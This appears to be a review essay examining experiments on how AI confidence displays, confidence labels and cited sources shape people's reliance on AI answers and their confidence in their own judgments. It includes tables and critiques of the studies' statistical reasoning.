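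The researchers divided participants equally among four versions of the same answers. The first had no uncertainty display. The second had a red bar showing a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. The third had a diagram of the answer's main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The fourth shaded uncertain words in red, and participants could point at a word to see its score or hide the shading on words that scored below a level they chose.

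| | No display | Whole answer | Reasoning steps | Single words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Right answers accepted | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Self-confidence (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

Marking single words raised agreement, though one might expect covering an answer in red to lower it. Agreement rose by 5.9 points for right answers and 5.6 points for wrong ones, so accuracy stayed about the same.

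Villavicencio and colleagues also report a second set of figures for this split, in which people without a display accepted 47.2% of wrong answers. Compared with those figures, marking words raised acceptance of wrong answers by 11 points and of right answers by 6. The first set, used in the table, is probably more reliable because its averages match the overall agreement rates. Marking words did not make people more selective in either set.

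Word-level scores may reassure people because they measure the probability of each word rather than the probability that the claim is true. A model can give "often" and "commonly" low probabilities simply because either word would fit, and it can give a drug's name a high probability while being wrong about the drug. Readers may assume that the unmarked words, which may be most of the answer, have been checked. The study didn't test this explanation. Some participants said the shading directed their attention to what needed checking, while others called it visual noise.

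Like the whole-answer display, the step-by-step one lowered people's confidence in their own answers without a significant effect on agreement. A person who goes from 85% sure of "yes" to 75% sure will still answer "yes". The study recorded self-confidence only while the display was in use, so it doesn't show whether the change lasted.

The step-by-step display also reduced checking. Participants clicked a link in 32% of cases, compared with 56% without a display, and searched the web in 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a check in itself and saw less need to look elsewhere. This is plausible, since 12 people in that group said they had not verified answers despite seeing the uncertainty, compared with 5 and 4 in the other two display groups.

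People who checked less were no less accurate. The answers were hard to look up, and one participant who reported verifying carefully and feeling very confident got only half of the questions right. If answers were easy to find, the same drop in checking could reduce accuracy.

#### Did the displays change confidence in the AI?

The paper reports incompatible results on whether the step-by-step display raised confidence in the AI. In its main analysis, average confidence was 3.58 without a display and 3.44 with the step-by-step display, and there were no significant differences between the four groups. A later exploratory analysis gives 3.24 and 3.52 for the same two groups, which reverses their order. The paper uses these later figures to argue that showing the reasoning raised confidence in the AI.

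Villavicencio and colleagues also report confidence separately for right and wrong answers, which helps to decide between the two. Without a display, confidence averaged 4.20 for right answers and 2.80 for wrong ones. Each participant saw four of each, so the overall average should be about 3.50. The step-by-step figures, 3.72 and 3.15, give an overall average of about 3.44. Both averages are much closer to those in the main analysis, so the claim that the diagram raised confidence in the AI has little support.

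On the same averages, people told right answers from wrong ones best when they saw no uncertainty information. Without a display, their confidence was 1.40 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The difference was 0.96 points with marked words, 0.82 with a whole-answer score and 0.57 with the step-by-step diagram. One possible reason is that the model's scores were overconfident or unrelated to its errors, and led people to rely less on their own impressions. But the paper reports no significant interaction between correctness and display for confidence, which is hard to reconcile with differences this large. Someone should recheck the data before relying on either result.

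#### Three displays, three kinds of score

The displays differed in level of detail, in the source of their scores and in visual design. The researchers prompted the model for a single number to score the whole answer. To score the steps, they prompted it for a number for each argument and then adjusted those numbers by a published method. They scored the words using the model's output probabilities. The word-level result could therefore come from the level of detail, the source of the scores, the red shading or the slider.

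Villavicencio and colleagues did this on purpose. They argue that each level of detail needs its own method in practice, and that using one design for all three would have meant testing displays nobody would build. They also compared the versions by hand to remove obvious conflicts, such as a low overall uncertainty shown above steps marked very uncertain. The experiment is therefore a fair comparison of three complete designs, but it doesn't show whether finer detail would raise agreement if the scores and visual style stayed the same.

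The increase in agreement also needs to be replicated because it was one of ten outcomes that the researchers recorded for every question and compared across the groups. It was significant at the 5% level, but a few such comparisons would come out significant by chance even if none of the displays had any effect.

### High and low confidence labels

Warren and colleagues ran a much larger and much simpler experiment. Its 5,151 American participants all used AI at least monthly, and each looked at one screenshot of a chat for at least 30 seconds. The chat showed a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and an answer that was either right or wrong.

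Some people saw the answer alone. For others, the researchers added a "high" or "low" confidence label, the same message in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), a row of source icons, or source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence. The confidence level shown was unrelated to whether the answer was right.

People gave answers marked high confidence an average accuracy rating of 3.77 out of 5, and those marked low confidence 3.62. Right and wrong answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62, respectively. The arbitrary confidence signal therefore affected ratings as much as correctness did. Its effect was about the same for right and wrong answers, so people rated wrong answers marked high confidence about as accurate as right answers marked low confidence.

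Both effects were small. Even answers marked as low confidence were rated above the middle of the scale, and the wrong answers included advice to water a snake plant every day. Participants judged only one screenshot and didn't have to use the information, so they had little reason to study it. Real users might pay more attention to a confidence label when a mistake would have consequences for them. The study measured only ratings, so it can't show whether the labels would have changed what people did.

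The form of the signal mattered less than its level. Percentages produced the lowest trust before people learned the right answer, although most of the eight interviewees had said they preferred percentages to labels. The differences were slight, and ratings often did not differ from those of people who saw no signal. People rated medical answers as less accurate overall. Warren and colleagues also suggest that confidence signals worked less well for medical questions, but their test of perceived accuracy found no significant interaction between topic and confidence level.

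The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right and asked again how much they trusted the chatbot. The type of signal no longer made a significant difference, but whether the answer had been right made a very large one. This is what one would expect if people had used the signals as evidence about the answer, because a label suggesting that an answer may be wrong adds nothing for someone who already knows. The signals may still help or harm people in ordinary use, where nobody tells them the right answer and they may act on a wrong one before they find out.

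Warren and colleagues also conclude that confident mistakes are especially damaging to trust, but their results do not establish this. After the announcement, trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence, but the two groups started from different levels. Suppose trust begins at 3.5 with a high-confidence label and 3.3 with a low one, and ends at 2.9 in both groups. Trust has fallen further in the first group but is no lower than in the second. Showing that confident mistakes are worse would require comparing trust after the announcement between people who saw wrong answers labeled high-confidence and people who saw wrong answers labeled low-confidence.

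### Sources as a signal and as evidence

Readers can check a source, unlike a confidence score. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users, Warren and colleagues found that looking for more information online and reading the AI's sources were among the most common ways of checking answers. Asking the AI about its confidence was among the least common.

Sources can also reassure people who never open them. In the experiment, the source icons were part of a static picture, so participants could not open the sources. They still gave the version with icons and a confidence sentence the highest rating for providing enough information to judge the answer. This rating was significantly higher than the one for the confidence bubble, but only by 0.16 points on the five-point scale. It did not depend on whether the stated confidence was high or low.

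Similarly, participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment who were given working links said they had used their own reading of the linked sources for about two-thirds of the answers, but they had clicked on a link for only about a third. Faulty memory or a wish to look careful may explain some of the difference. One participant gave another explanation, saying that a link whose title matched the AI's answer was enough to make the answer seem right.

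In earlier experiments cited by Warren and colleagues, sources made people more confident in AI answers. People who checked the sources became better at deciding when to rely on the AI, though they still accepted some wrong answers. In another study Warren and colleagues cite, highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers.

The form of the supporting evidence also affects reliance. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) gave people AI answers, 70% of them right, along with either the source document, passages retrieved from it, or supporting text written by a language model. People given the model's text trusted and accepted the AI's answers more, and were far worse at spotting wrong ones, than people given the document or the passages. Their overall accuracy was not detectably lower, presumably because they also accepted more of the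 right answers, which were in the majority. Measuring only overall accuracy could therefore miss the increase in overreliance.

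## How an AI's stated confidence shifts people's confidence in themselves

An AI's stated confidence can also change people's confidence in their own answers. Someone who works with an AI that keeps reporting 80% or 90% confidence may become surer of their own answers, including those they give without its help. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls this confidence alignment. The term comes from research on pairs of people, who tend to report increasingly similar confidence when they work together.

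### Three rounds of predictions

The 270 participants used eight facts about a person, such as age, education and occupation, to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 alone again, with different questions in each set. They answered by moving a slider to one side for "more" or the other for "less", and moved it further from the center the more confident they were, from 51% to 100%.

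In the middle stage, the AI was right on 32 of the 40 questions and its average confidence was 80.4%, so it was almost perfectly calibrated on average. Participants working without its help were right about 64% of the time. A third of the participants had the AI as an adviser and made the final decision after seeing its answer. Another third had it as a peer, and the system adopted whichever answer had the higher confidence. The rest watched the AI make every final decision. Half of each group learnt after every question whether they had been right.

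In all three roles, participants gave their own prediction and self-confidence on each question before they saw the AI's answer to it, so the AI could affect their self-confidence only through its output on earlier questions. NUS Computing's *When AI Confidence Rubs Off on Us* (2025), the university's own account of the study, reverses this order.

Li and colleagues measured alignment as the distance between a participant's average self-confidence in a stage and the AI's confidence of 80.4%. If someone averaged 70% alone and 73% with the AI, the distance would fall from 10.4 points to 7.4. The table shows how much the average distance had fallen since the first stage, in standard deviations.

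| | With the AI | Alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Without feedback | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| With feedback | 0.32 | 0.18 (not significant) |

About 70% of the reduction remained after the AI was removed. The AI's role made no detectable difference, so people who only watched it decide changed their confidence about as much as those it advised.

These shifts are modest. In the adviser groups, the distance in the second stage averaged 7.9 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 5.2. If distances varied by about that much throughout, 0.42 standard deviations would be roughly 2 percentage points.

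### Whether the AI caused the change

The experiment had no group that completed all three stages without an AI. In the second stage, only 25 of the 270 participants were more confident on average than the AI, so almost any general rise in confidence would have counted as alignment. Participants may have become more confident with practice, or the questions in the later stages may have looked easier. Accuracy didn't change between stages, which is evidence against learning, but participants may still have felt that they had learnt.

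Li and colleagues reply that some participants who began more confident than the AI came down towards its level. But some of them would have come down anyway, because people with extreme scores on a first measurement tend to score closer to the average on a second. The effect of feedback doesn't show what caused confidence to rise either, because seeing one's own mistakes would limit a rise from any cause.

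The first of three studies in *Are You Really Sure?* comes closer to the missing comparison. Its 94 participants predicted incomes with an AI that either showed its confidence or gave only its answer. The calibration error of the participants' own first answers did not differ significantly between the two groups. This is weak evidence against people's confidence aligning with the AI's, because the AI's confidence averaged only 75% and a small shift towards it might hardly have changed anyone's calibration error.

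Later descriptions of the 2025 experiment claim more than its design can support. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a paper on how AI affects people's views of their own ability, says that participants who had worked with "high-confidence AI" stayed more confident afterwards, and calls the transfer of confidence a robust mechanism. NUS Computing says that a hesitant AI made people less sure. The experiment used only one AI, with one average level of confidence, so it did not compare a confident AI with a hesitant one, or either with no AI.

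### What a shift does to calibration

Suppose a participant is right 65% of the time and 70% confident on average, and works with an AI that averages 90% confidence. If her confidence moves a third of the way towards the AI's, it rises to 76.7%. Her overconfidence then grows from 5 points to 11.7, even though her accuracy hasn't changed.

A hesitant AI can make people underconfident. Someone who is right 75% of the time and 75% confident is perfectly calibrated. If they work with an AI whose stated confidence averages 55%, and their own confidence moves a third of the way towards the AI's, it falls to 68.3%. If their accuracy stays the same, they are now underconfident by 6.7 points.

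In general, if a person has accuracy $a$ and confidence $c$, the AI's average confidence is $g$, and the person moves a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards it, their new overconfidence is

$$c' - a = (1-\lambda)(c-a) + \lambda(g-a)$$

This formula depends on how far the AI's confidence lies from the person's accuracy, not on the AI's own accuracy. Even a perfectly calibrated AI will therefore push people towards overconfidence if it is better at the task than they are. This was the case in the experiment, where the AI was right 80% of the time and people were right 64% of the time.

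Of the 270 participants, 201 were overconfident in the second stage but less confident than the AI, so moving their confidence closer to the AI's made their calibration worse. Among these 201, those whose confidence was closer to the AI's tended to have larger calibration errors (the correlation between distance and error was −0.80 after adjusting for accuracy). Most of this relationship is arithmetic, though Li and colleagues present it as confirmation. If a person's accuracy is 64% and their confidence lies between that and the AI's 80.4%, their overconfidence and their distance from the AI must add up to 16.4 points, so one can shrink only if the other grows.

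Some independent evidence also points to worse calibration. More accurate participants were slightly more confident in the first stage (a correlation of 0.17), but not detectably so in the later stages (0.06 and 0.03). With 270 people, though, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.06, so the difference between the stages could be due to chance.

After seeing the AI's advice, participants in the adviser groups reported confidence in their final answers that was on average only 3.0 points from the AI's. They ended up agreeing with the AI on 88% of the questions, and the AI was right on 80%, so a final confidence near 80% was about right. Adopting an AI's confidence along with its answer is reasonable when the AI is well calibrated, but it does harm when people apply that confidence to their own answers.

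People's final confidence can also rise without good reason. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), a study of people labelling news with AI help, participants' average confidence rose from 5.29 to 5.75 after they saw the AI's prediction and explanation, but their agreement with the reference labels stayed at about 50%.

### Following whichever party is more confident

A common proposal for combining people and AI is to adopt the answer of whichever is surer. If a person's confidence moves part of the way towards the AI's confidence in the *same* answer, the rule picks the same answer as before, because whichever was surer remains surer. Full alignment would produce a tie, and the rule could not choose between them.

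The rule goes wrong when people absorb the AI's *average* confidence and carry it over to other questions, as Li and colleagues' participants appear to have done. Suppose the woman in the first example reaches a hard question on which the AI gives its answer only 74%, and suppose that figure is accurate. At her original 70%, the rule would have picked the AI's answer. At 76.7% it picks hers. If the question has two possible answers, the two disagree, and their errors are independent, the AI is right with probability

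$$\frac{0.74\times0.35}{0.74\times0.35+0.26\times0.65} = 0.61$$

so the rule has exchanged a 61% chance of being right for a 39% chance. An AI that is usually confident has made her too sure of herself on the questions where it has doubts.

The hesitant AI causes the reverse error. It has lowered the man's confidence from 75% to 68.3%, so his answer will lose to the AI's on a question where the AI states 72% confidence. Yet when the two disagree on such a question, his answer is more likely to be right (54% against 46%).

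People who make the final decision themselves seem to apply a looser version of the same rule. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of confidence in a first answer was associated with about 42% lower odds of switching to a conflicting AI recommendation. The reported test statistics imply a small sample of about 27 participants. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) also found that people who were more confident in themselves delegated fewer tasks to an AI, even after controlling for how accurate they thought the AI was, though perceived AI accuracy mattered more.

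Li and colleagues examined whether alignment between human and AI confidence lowered joint accuracy. When the AI was a peer, participants with larger calibration errors belonged to less accurate teams (a correlation of −0.43), and those teams more often adopted the wrong answer when only one party was right. When the AI was an adviser, the correlation with joint accuracy was −0.22. Differences in skill could produce both results without any alignment, because a less accurate participant with ordinary confidence has a larger calibration error and also brings more wrong answers to the team. The experiment is therefore consistent with alignment lowering joint accuracy, but it doesn't measure how much alignment lowers it, if at all.

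### Imitation or learning

Li and colleagues think people imitate the AI's confidence, perhaps without noticing. But people could also be making a rational inference. Someone new to predicting incomes doesn't know how predictable incomes are, so an AI's reported confidence of 80% on typical cases is evidence that the task is easier than it looks, and a reason to become somewhat more confident.

Participants could also have learnt about their own accuracy from how often the AI agreed with them. In the adviser groups, at least 69% of first answers matched the AI's. If a person is right with probability $a$, the AI is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the two should agree on a fraction $0.8a + 0.2(1-a)$ of two-option questions. This equals 0.69 when $a = 0.82$. A participant who believed the AI was right 80% of the time and noticed how often it agreed with them could reasonably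 have concluded that they were right about 82% of the time.

The true figure was about 64%. At that rate, independent errors would have produced agreement on only 58% of questions. People and the AI evidently made many of the same mistakes, perhaps because both relied on obvious cues such as education, and people could take their agreement on wrong answers as confirmation. The learning would follow a rational process but still leave people overconfident.

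Most of the findings fit this explanation as well as they fit imitation. If participants were learning about the task, the effect should last into the third stage, because the new questions were of the same kind. It should also be the same whether the AI was an adviser or a peer, and smaller when people can see their own results. Participants with feedback still shifted their confidence in the second stage, after seeing how they had done on 40 questions, which is harder to explain. But 40 results give a person's accuracy only to within about 15 percentage points either way, so these participants still had something to learn.

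A better test would be to tell some participants that a computer had drawn the AI's confidence figures at random. People who were learning from the figures should then ignore them, while the confidence of people who were imitating should still move towards them. Researchers could also use the existing data to check whether people who happened to agree with the AI more often gained more confidence, as they should have if they were learning from agreement.

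### Setting the AI's confidence wrong on purpose

In an earlier pair of experiments, three members of the same team varied an AI's confidence. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. (They later retitled the paper *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust*.) The AI was right 70% of the time in every condition, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%. People gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. Unaided, they were right on about 65% of the photographs.

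Each experiment had 126 participants. In the second experiment, the researchers told people beforehand whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and gave them feedback on ten practice photographs. The switching rates in the table appear to be percentages of the cases where people initially disagreed with the AI.

| AI's average confidence | Told about its calibration | Switched to the AI's answer | Trust in its predictions (1–7) | Gain in accuracy (points) |
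|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 40% | 4.99 | 6.5 |
| 70% | No | 57% | 5.17 | 11.9 |
| 80% | No | 70% | 5.22 | 7.2 |
| 60% | Yes | 45% | 4.42 | 7.0 |
| 70% | Yes | 59% | 5.01 | 12.5 |
| 80% | Yes | 46% | 4.42 | 8.0 |

An error of 10 points in the AI's stated confidence, in either direction, lowered people's accuracy by about 5 points. Without help, only 29% recognised the underconfident AI and 26% the overconfident one, and most thought the confidence scores were about right.

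The overconfident AI's extra confidence made people switch answers more often, but all the additional switching was to wrong answers. This is a little odd, because adding 10 points to every score should have made both right and wrong answers more persuasive. The overconfident AI's scores may also have been worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, in which case the lost accuracy isn't due to overconfidence alone.

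When people were told that the AI's confidence was miscalibrated, about three-quarters of them could identify the problem, but accuracy hardly improved. People who knew that the AI overstated its confidence by 10 points trusted its predictions less and missed more of its correct answers, when they could have just subtracted 10 points from every score. The instructions may have contributed, since their example of overconfidence was an AI with a stated confidence of 90% that is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. Subtracting 20 points from the AI's average confidence of 80% leaves 60%, which is lower than people's own accuracy. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same reasoning should have made people trust the underconfident AI more, but they trusted it less.

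These experiments show that miscalibrated AI confidence distorts how much people rely on the AI. They measured people's general self-confidence, with questions such as whether they can handle whatever comes their way, but not their confidence in each answer. Whether an overconfident AI also makes people more overconfident in themselves remains untested. Combining this treatment with the three-stage design would be the obvious way to test it.

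### Training people to judge their own accuracy

If self-confidence is easy to shift, it may also be possible to correct. The second study in *Are You Really Sure?* tried three ways to correct it on 241 people who predicted incomes without an AI. One group had to say what might make their prediction wrong before they rated their confidence. Another could bet up to 10 coins on each prediction. The third made 20 practice predictions, saw after each one whether they had been right and whether their confidence had been too high or too low, and then saw a summary.

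All three groups made more accurate predictions than a control group, but only the first and third were better calibrated. The researchers suggest that the coins, at 200 to the dollar, were worth too little to matter. A more basic flaw is that the betting rule gave people no reason to distinguish being 55% sure from being 95% sure. A person who stakes $b$ coins with a probability $p$ of being right expects to win $b(2p-1)$, so they should bet the maximum whenever $p$ is above one half. A payment based on the Brier score would have given people a reason to distinguish the two.

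People were also poor judges of whether the training had worked. The control group was the worst calibrated, yet it rated its own confidence as more appropriate than the first and third groups rated theirs. Considering why one might be wrong was also the most tiring method, so the researchers chose practice with feedback for their third study.

That study had 117 participants, who always saw the AI's confidence. Participants who had practised with feedback were better calibrated in their first answers. When they disagreed with the AI, they more often chose whichever answer was given with more confidence. They rejected fewer of the AI's correct answers and were more accurate overall, but they accepted its wrong answers as often as the untrained group. Part of the benefit may have come from learning to predict incomes, because the practice included 20 answers that the untrained group never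 saw. A fairer control group would have seen the same answers without feedback on their own confidence.

Training of this kind needs questions with known answers, and its effects may wear off. Feedback continued throughout the 2025 alignment experiment, but in this study it stopped before people began working with the AI, and the main task lasted only 20 questions. It is therefore unclear whether well-calibrated people would stay that way after weeks of working with a very confident AI. *Beyond Awareness* (2025) explored the same idea in two further studies. One compared calibrated users in three conditions: without AI, with an ordinary two-step AI adviser, and with a personalised one. The paper concludes that designers should consider users' thinking styles, such as how much they enjoy effortful thought, as well as their calibration.

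## How people judge their own answers after using AI

Researchers measure people's confidence in AI-assisted answers in three ways. They ask people how confident they are in each answer, ask them afterwards how many they got right, or let them say "I don't know" and count how often they do.

For a perfectly consistent person, confidence in each answer would settle the other two. Someone whose confidence in answer $i$ is $c_i$ should expect a total score of $\sum_i c_i$. If a right answer earns $g$, a wrong one costs $l$ and declining costs nothing, they should answer only when

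$$c_i\,g > (1-c_i)\,l, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad c_i > \frac{l}{g+l}$$

A person who is 70% sure of each of 20 answers should expect to get 14 right. They should also answer all 20 if a wrong answer loses them as much as a right answer earns. People often do neither, so using AI can change one measure of confidence without changing another.

### Higher scores and the same overestimate

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of a study that later appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior*, describes two experiments. Participants worked through 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test with ChatGPT open beside them, and had to send it at least one message per problem. They rated their confidence in each answer on a slider from "unsure" to "certain", and at the end they estimated how many of the 20 they had got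 right.

The 246 people in the first experiment answered 13.0 problems correctly on average but estimated 16.5. The researchers compared them with an earlier sample of 3,543 people who had averaged 9.5 on the same problems without AI. For the second experiment, they recruited their own comparison group and promised everyone a bonus for an accurate estimate.

| Second experiment | Without AI | With ChatGPT |
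|---|---|---|
| Participants | 207 | 245 |
| Right answers out of 20 | 9.7 | 13.3 |
| Estimated right answers | 13.6 | 17.1 |
| Overestimate | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Confidence in right answers (0–100) | 77.6 | 86.0 |
| Confidence in wrong answers (0–100) | 73.0 | 82.6 |
| AUC | 0.61 | 0.62 |

People who used ChatGPT scored 3.6 points higher than people without AI and estimated their own scores 3.5 points higher. Those without AI overestimated their scores by almost 4 points, and the ChatGPT group overestimated by about the same amount.

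Press accounts tend to attribute the whole error to AI. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* does so in its title, and PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* suggests that AI assistance may inflate confidence. The first experiment gave some support for this, because the tendency to overestimate was about twice as strong as in the earlier sample, though that sample came from a different study. In the second experiment, the researchers recruited both groups in the same way and found no clear difference. But they excluded 43 of 250 people from the group without AI and only 5 of 250 from the ChatGPT group, mostly for finishing too fast, so this comparison is imperfect too.

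Ratings of single answers look even better for ChatGPT. Average confidence, weighted by how often people were right, was about 85 with ChatGPT and 75 without it, while accuracy was 67% and 49%. If the slider positions are read as percentages, people were overconfident by 18 points with ChatGPT and 27 without. That reading is uncertain because the ends of the slider were labeled with words, not probabilities.

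The two measures give different results because of the people who worked alone. Their average rating of 75 implies 15 right answers out of 20, but they estimated only 13.6. In the ChatGPT group, the ratings implied 17.0 and the estimate was 17.1. A study that collected only the ratings could therefore report that ChatGPT reduces overconfidence, while one that collected only the estimates could report that it makes no difference.

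Using ChatGPT also made no difference to how well people could tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Their AUC of 0.62 was close to that of the Irvine readers, who judged a model's answers, and many of these participants were doing much the same thing. In the first experiment, 59% described relying heavily on ChatGPT, often by pasting in the question and accepting the reply. People who do this are in effect estimating ChatGPT's score when they estimate their own. Participants thought ChatGPT alone would get about 17.7 of the 20 problems right, but it averaged 13.65 over 100 runs. They overestimated ChatGPT by about as much as they overestimated themselves.

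### Skill and self-assessment

Psychologists have often found that people who do badly on a test overestimate their results by more than people who do well, who may even underestimate theirs. This is the Dunning–Kruger effect. Fernandes and colleagues report that it disappeared when people used ChatGPT, but it still seems to be present in the raw scores from their first experiment.

| Score with ChatGPT | People | Average estimate | Overestimate |
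|---|---|---|---|
| 13 or lower (average 10.8) | 110 | 15.3 | 4.5 |
| 14 | 59 | 17.4 | 3.4 |
| 15 | 55 | 17.4 | 2.4 |
| 16 | 22 | 17.7 | 1.7 |

The lowest scorers still overestimated most. Some of this would happen even if everyone were equally biased, because nobody can estimate more than 20, which leaves high scorers less room for error. The researchers allowed for this with a statistical model. If a person's true share of right answers is $\Phi(\theta)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\theta$ is skill, the model predicts that they will estimate

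$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta+b}{\sigma}\right)$$

A positive bias $b$ raises everyone's estimate. A $\sigma$ above 1 flattens the relation between skill and estimates, so weak performers overestimate more than $b$ alone would explain. The researchers call the pattern a Dunning–Kruger effect only when $b$ is above 0 and $\sigma$ is above 1.

In the second experiment, $\sigma$ was 1.53 without AI and 1.13 with ChatGPT, and the 95% interval for the ChatGPT group ran from 0.93 to 1.36. By the model's central estimates, a person without AI who gets 30% right will estimate 56%, and one who gets 80% right will estimate 85%. People with the same scores who use ChatGPT will estimate 54% and 90%. The weaker person still overestimates by more (24 points against 10), but the gap between the two is smaller than without AI (26 against 5). The evidence shows that the effect weakened. The interval includes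 1, so the effect may have vanished, but it also includes values at which a moderate effect would remain.

A score earned with ChatGPT is also a poor measure of a person's own skill. More than half of the participants in the first experiment scored 14, 15 or 16, close to ChatGPT's average, and nobody scored higher. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* argues that AI weakens the link between competence and self-assessment, because beginners can now produce work that looks like an expert's and judge themselves by it. This is a plausible explanation of the results, but participants in the ChatGPT groups never solved the problems alone, so the study can't show whether weak reasoners misjudge their assisted scores more than strong ones do. Having each person solve half of the problems without AI would test this.

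The researchers also found that people who claimed more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores by more. The correlations were 0.21 and 0.20, so claimed technical knowledge accounted for only about 4% of the variation in overestimates, though Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, calls the finding "a very striking effect" in Aalto's announcement. The questionnaire's two other scales, for critical appraisal and practical use of AI, had weaker and mostly non-significant relationships with the error.

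### Accepting wrong answers

ChatGPT was right about two-thirds of the time in those experiments, and nobody controlled which answers it got wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026) controlled this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, using three experiments with 1,372 people. They tested whether people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny, which they call "cognitive surrender."

The experiments used questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people answered seven such questions alone, and another 238 could consult a chatbot. For each question, the researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

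People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the questions, and when they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The 80% overstates the chatbot's influence, because people working alone were wrong 54% of the time, and many of those who followed the wrong advice would presumably have chosen the same answer anyway. The change in accuracy is a fairer measure. People without the chatbot got 46% of questions right, while those who had it, whether or not they consulted it, got 71% right when it was set to be correct and 32% right when it was set to be wrong.

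At the end, everyone gave a single rating of their confidence in their answers. It averaged 65% without the chatbot and 77% with it. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, so people who had it were about 51% accurate overall. They were overconfident by about 26 points, compared with about 20 for those working alone. Access to the chatbot raised confidence by 12 points and accuracy by 5, so almost half of the extra confidence was justified.

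People's confidence barely changed with how often the chatbot had given them wrong answers, which varied by chance. Each additional wrong answer lowered a person's expected accuracy by about 5.6 points (the 39.5-point difference between the two kinds of question, divided by seven), but lowered their confidence by only 1.1 points. The 95% interval for the change in confidence ran from a fall of 2.9 points to a rise of 0.6, so even the largest fall in that range is about half of what accurate self-assessment would require. The overall figure of 77% was a modest overestimate on average, but a large one for people who happened to get mostly bad advice, and they had little way of knowing this.

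People who trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more and followed its wrong answers more often, while those who scored higher on a two-minute intelligence test followed them less often.

### Saying "I don't know"

Participants in both of those studies had to answer every question. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), participants could decline. Declining is a useful measure of confidence because it is a decision rather than a rating, and because it often matters in practice. An unsure person who declines can look up the answer or ask someone else, while one who commits to a wrong answer may act on it.

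The five experiments asked 3,132 participants the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Some participants could ask an AI, which almost always got these questions wrong. In experiment 1a the AI answered live, but it failed to respond to about 10% of requests. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment (1b) with recorded answers, which they also used in the later experiments. In experiment 4 the AI's answer appeared automatically. In the paid conditions, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents and declining to answer cost nothing.

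| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, unpaid | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b, unpaid | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With the AI available, people almost stopped declining to answer, even when they hadn't asked for its advice. Across the unpaid conditions, correct answers fell from 27.5% of all questions without the AI to 9.2% with it. Both percentages count a declined question as not correct, so the fall can't be explained by people wrongly answering questions they would otherwise have declined. The AI must have replaced some answers that people would have got right without it.

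In Experiment 2, participants also rated their confidence after each question. Without AI or payment, their average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 and 28% of their answers were correct, so on average they were calibrated to within 2 points. With the AI, their average confidence was 75.9 and 10% of their answers were correct, so they were overconfident by about 66 points.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. Their results could also occur if AI raises people's confidence and leaves the threshold unchanged. Suppose someone always declines when they are less than 30% sure. Alone, they will decline often, because many of their guesses fall below 30%. With an AI answer that they are 76% sure is right, they will hardly ever decline. The confidence ratings from experiment 2 could distinguish the two explanations.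 If AI lowers the threshold, then among people who report the same confidence, those with AI should decline less often.

The measure also depends on how researchers run the experiment. Unpaid participants without AI declined 32% to 44% of the questions in four of the experiments but only 17% in experiment 2. The researchers suspect that asking people to rate their confidence encouraged them to guess. They also recorded only whether people answered, so a tentative "green?" counted the same as a firm answer. A rate of 44% is therefore a poor guide to how unsure people were. Comparing people who used AI with a group that did the same task without it is much more informative.

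### When the AI is chosen to fail

The main objection to the film experiments is that the researchers chose the questions because the AI got them wrong. This choice was reasonable because, if the AI had usually been right, people would have been sensible to accept its answers, and a fall in "I don't know" responses would have shown only that they knew more. Using wrong answers shows how people behave when the AI gives them an answer that doesn't add to their knowledge.

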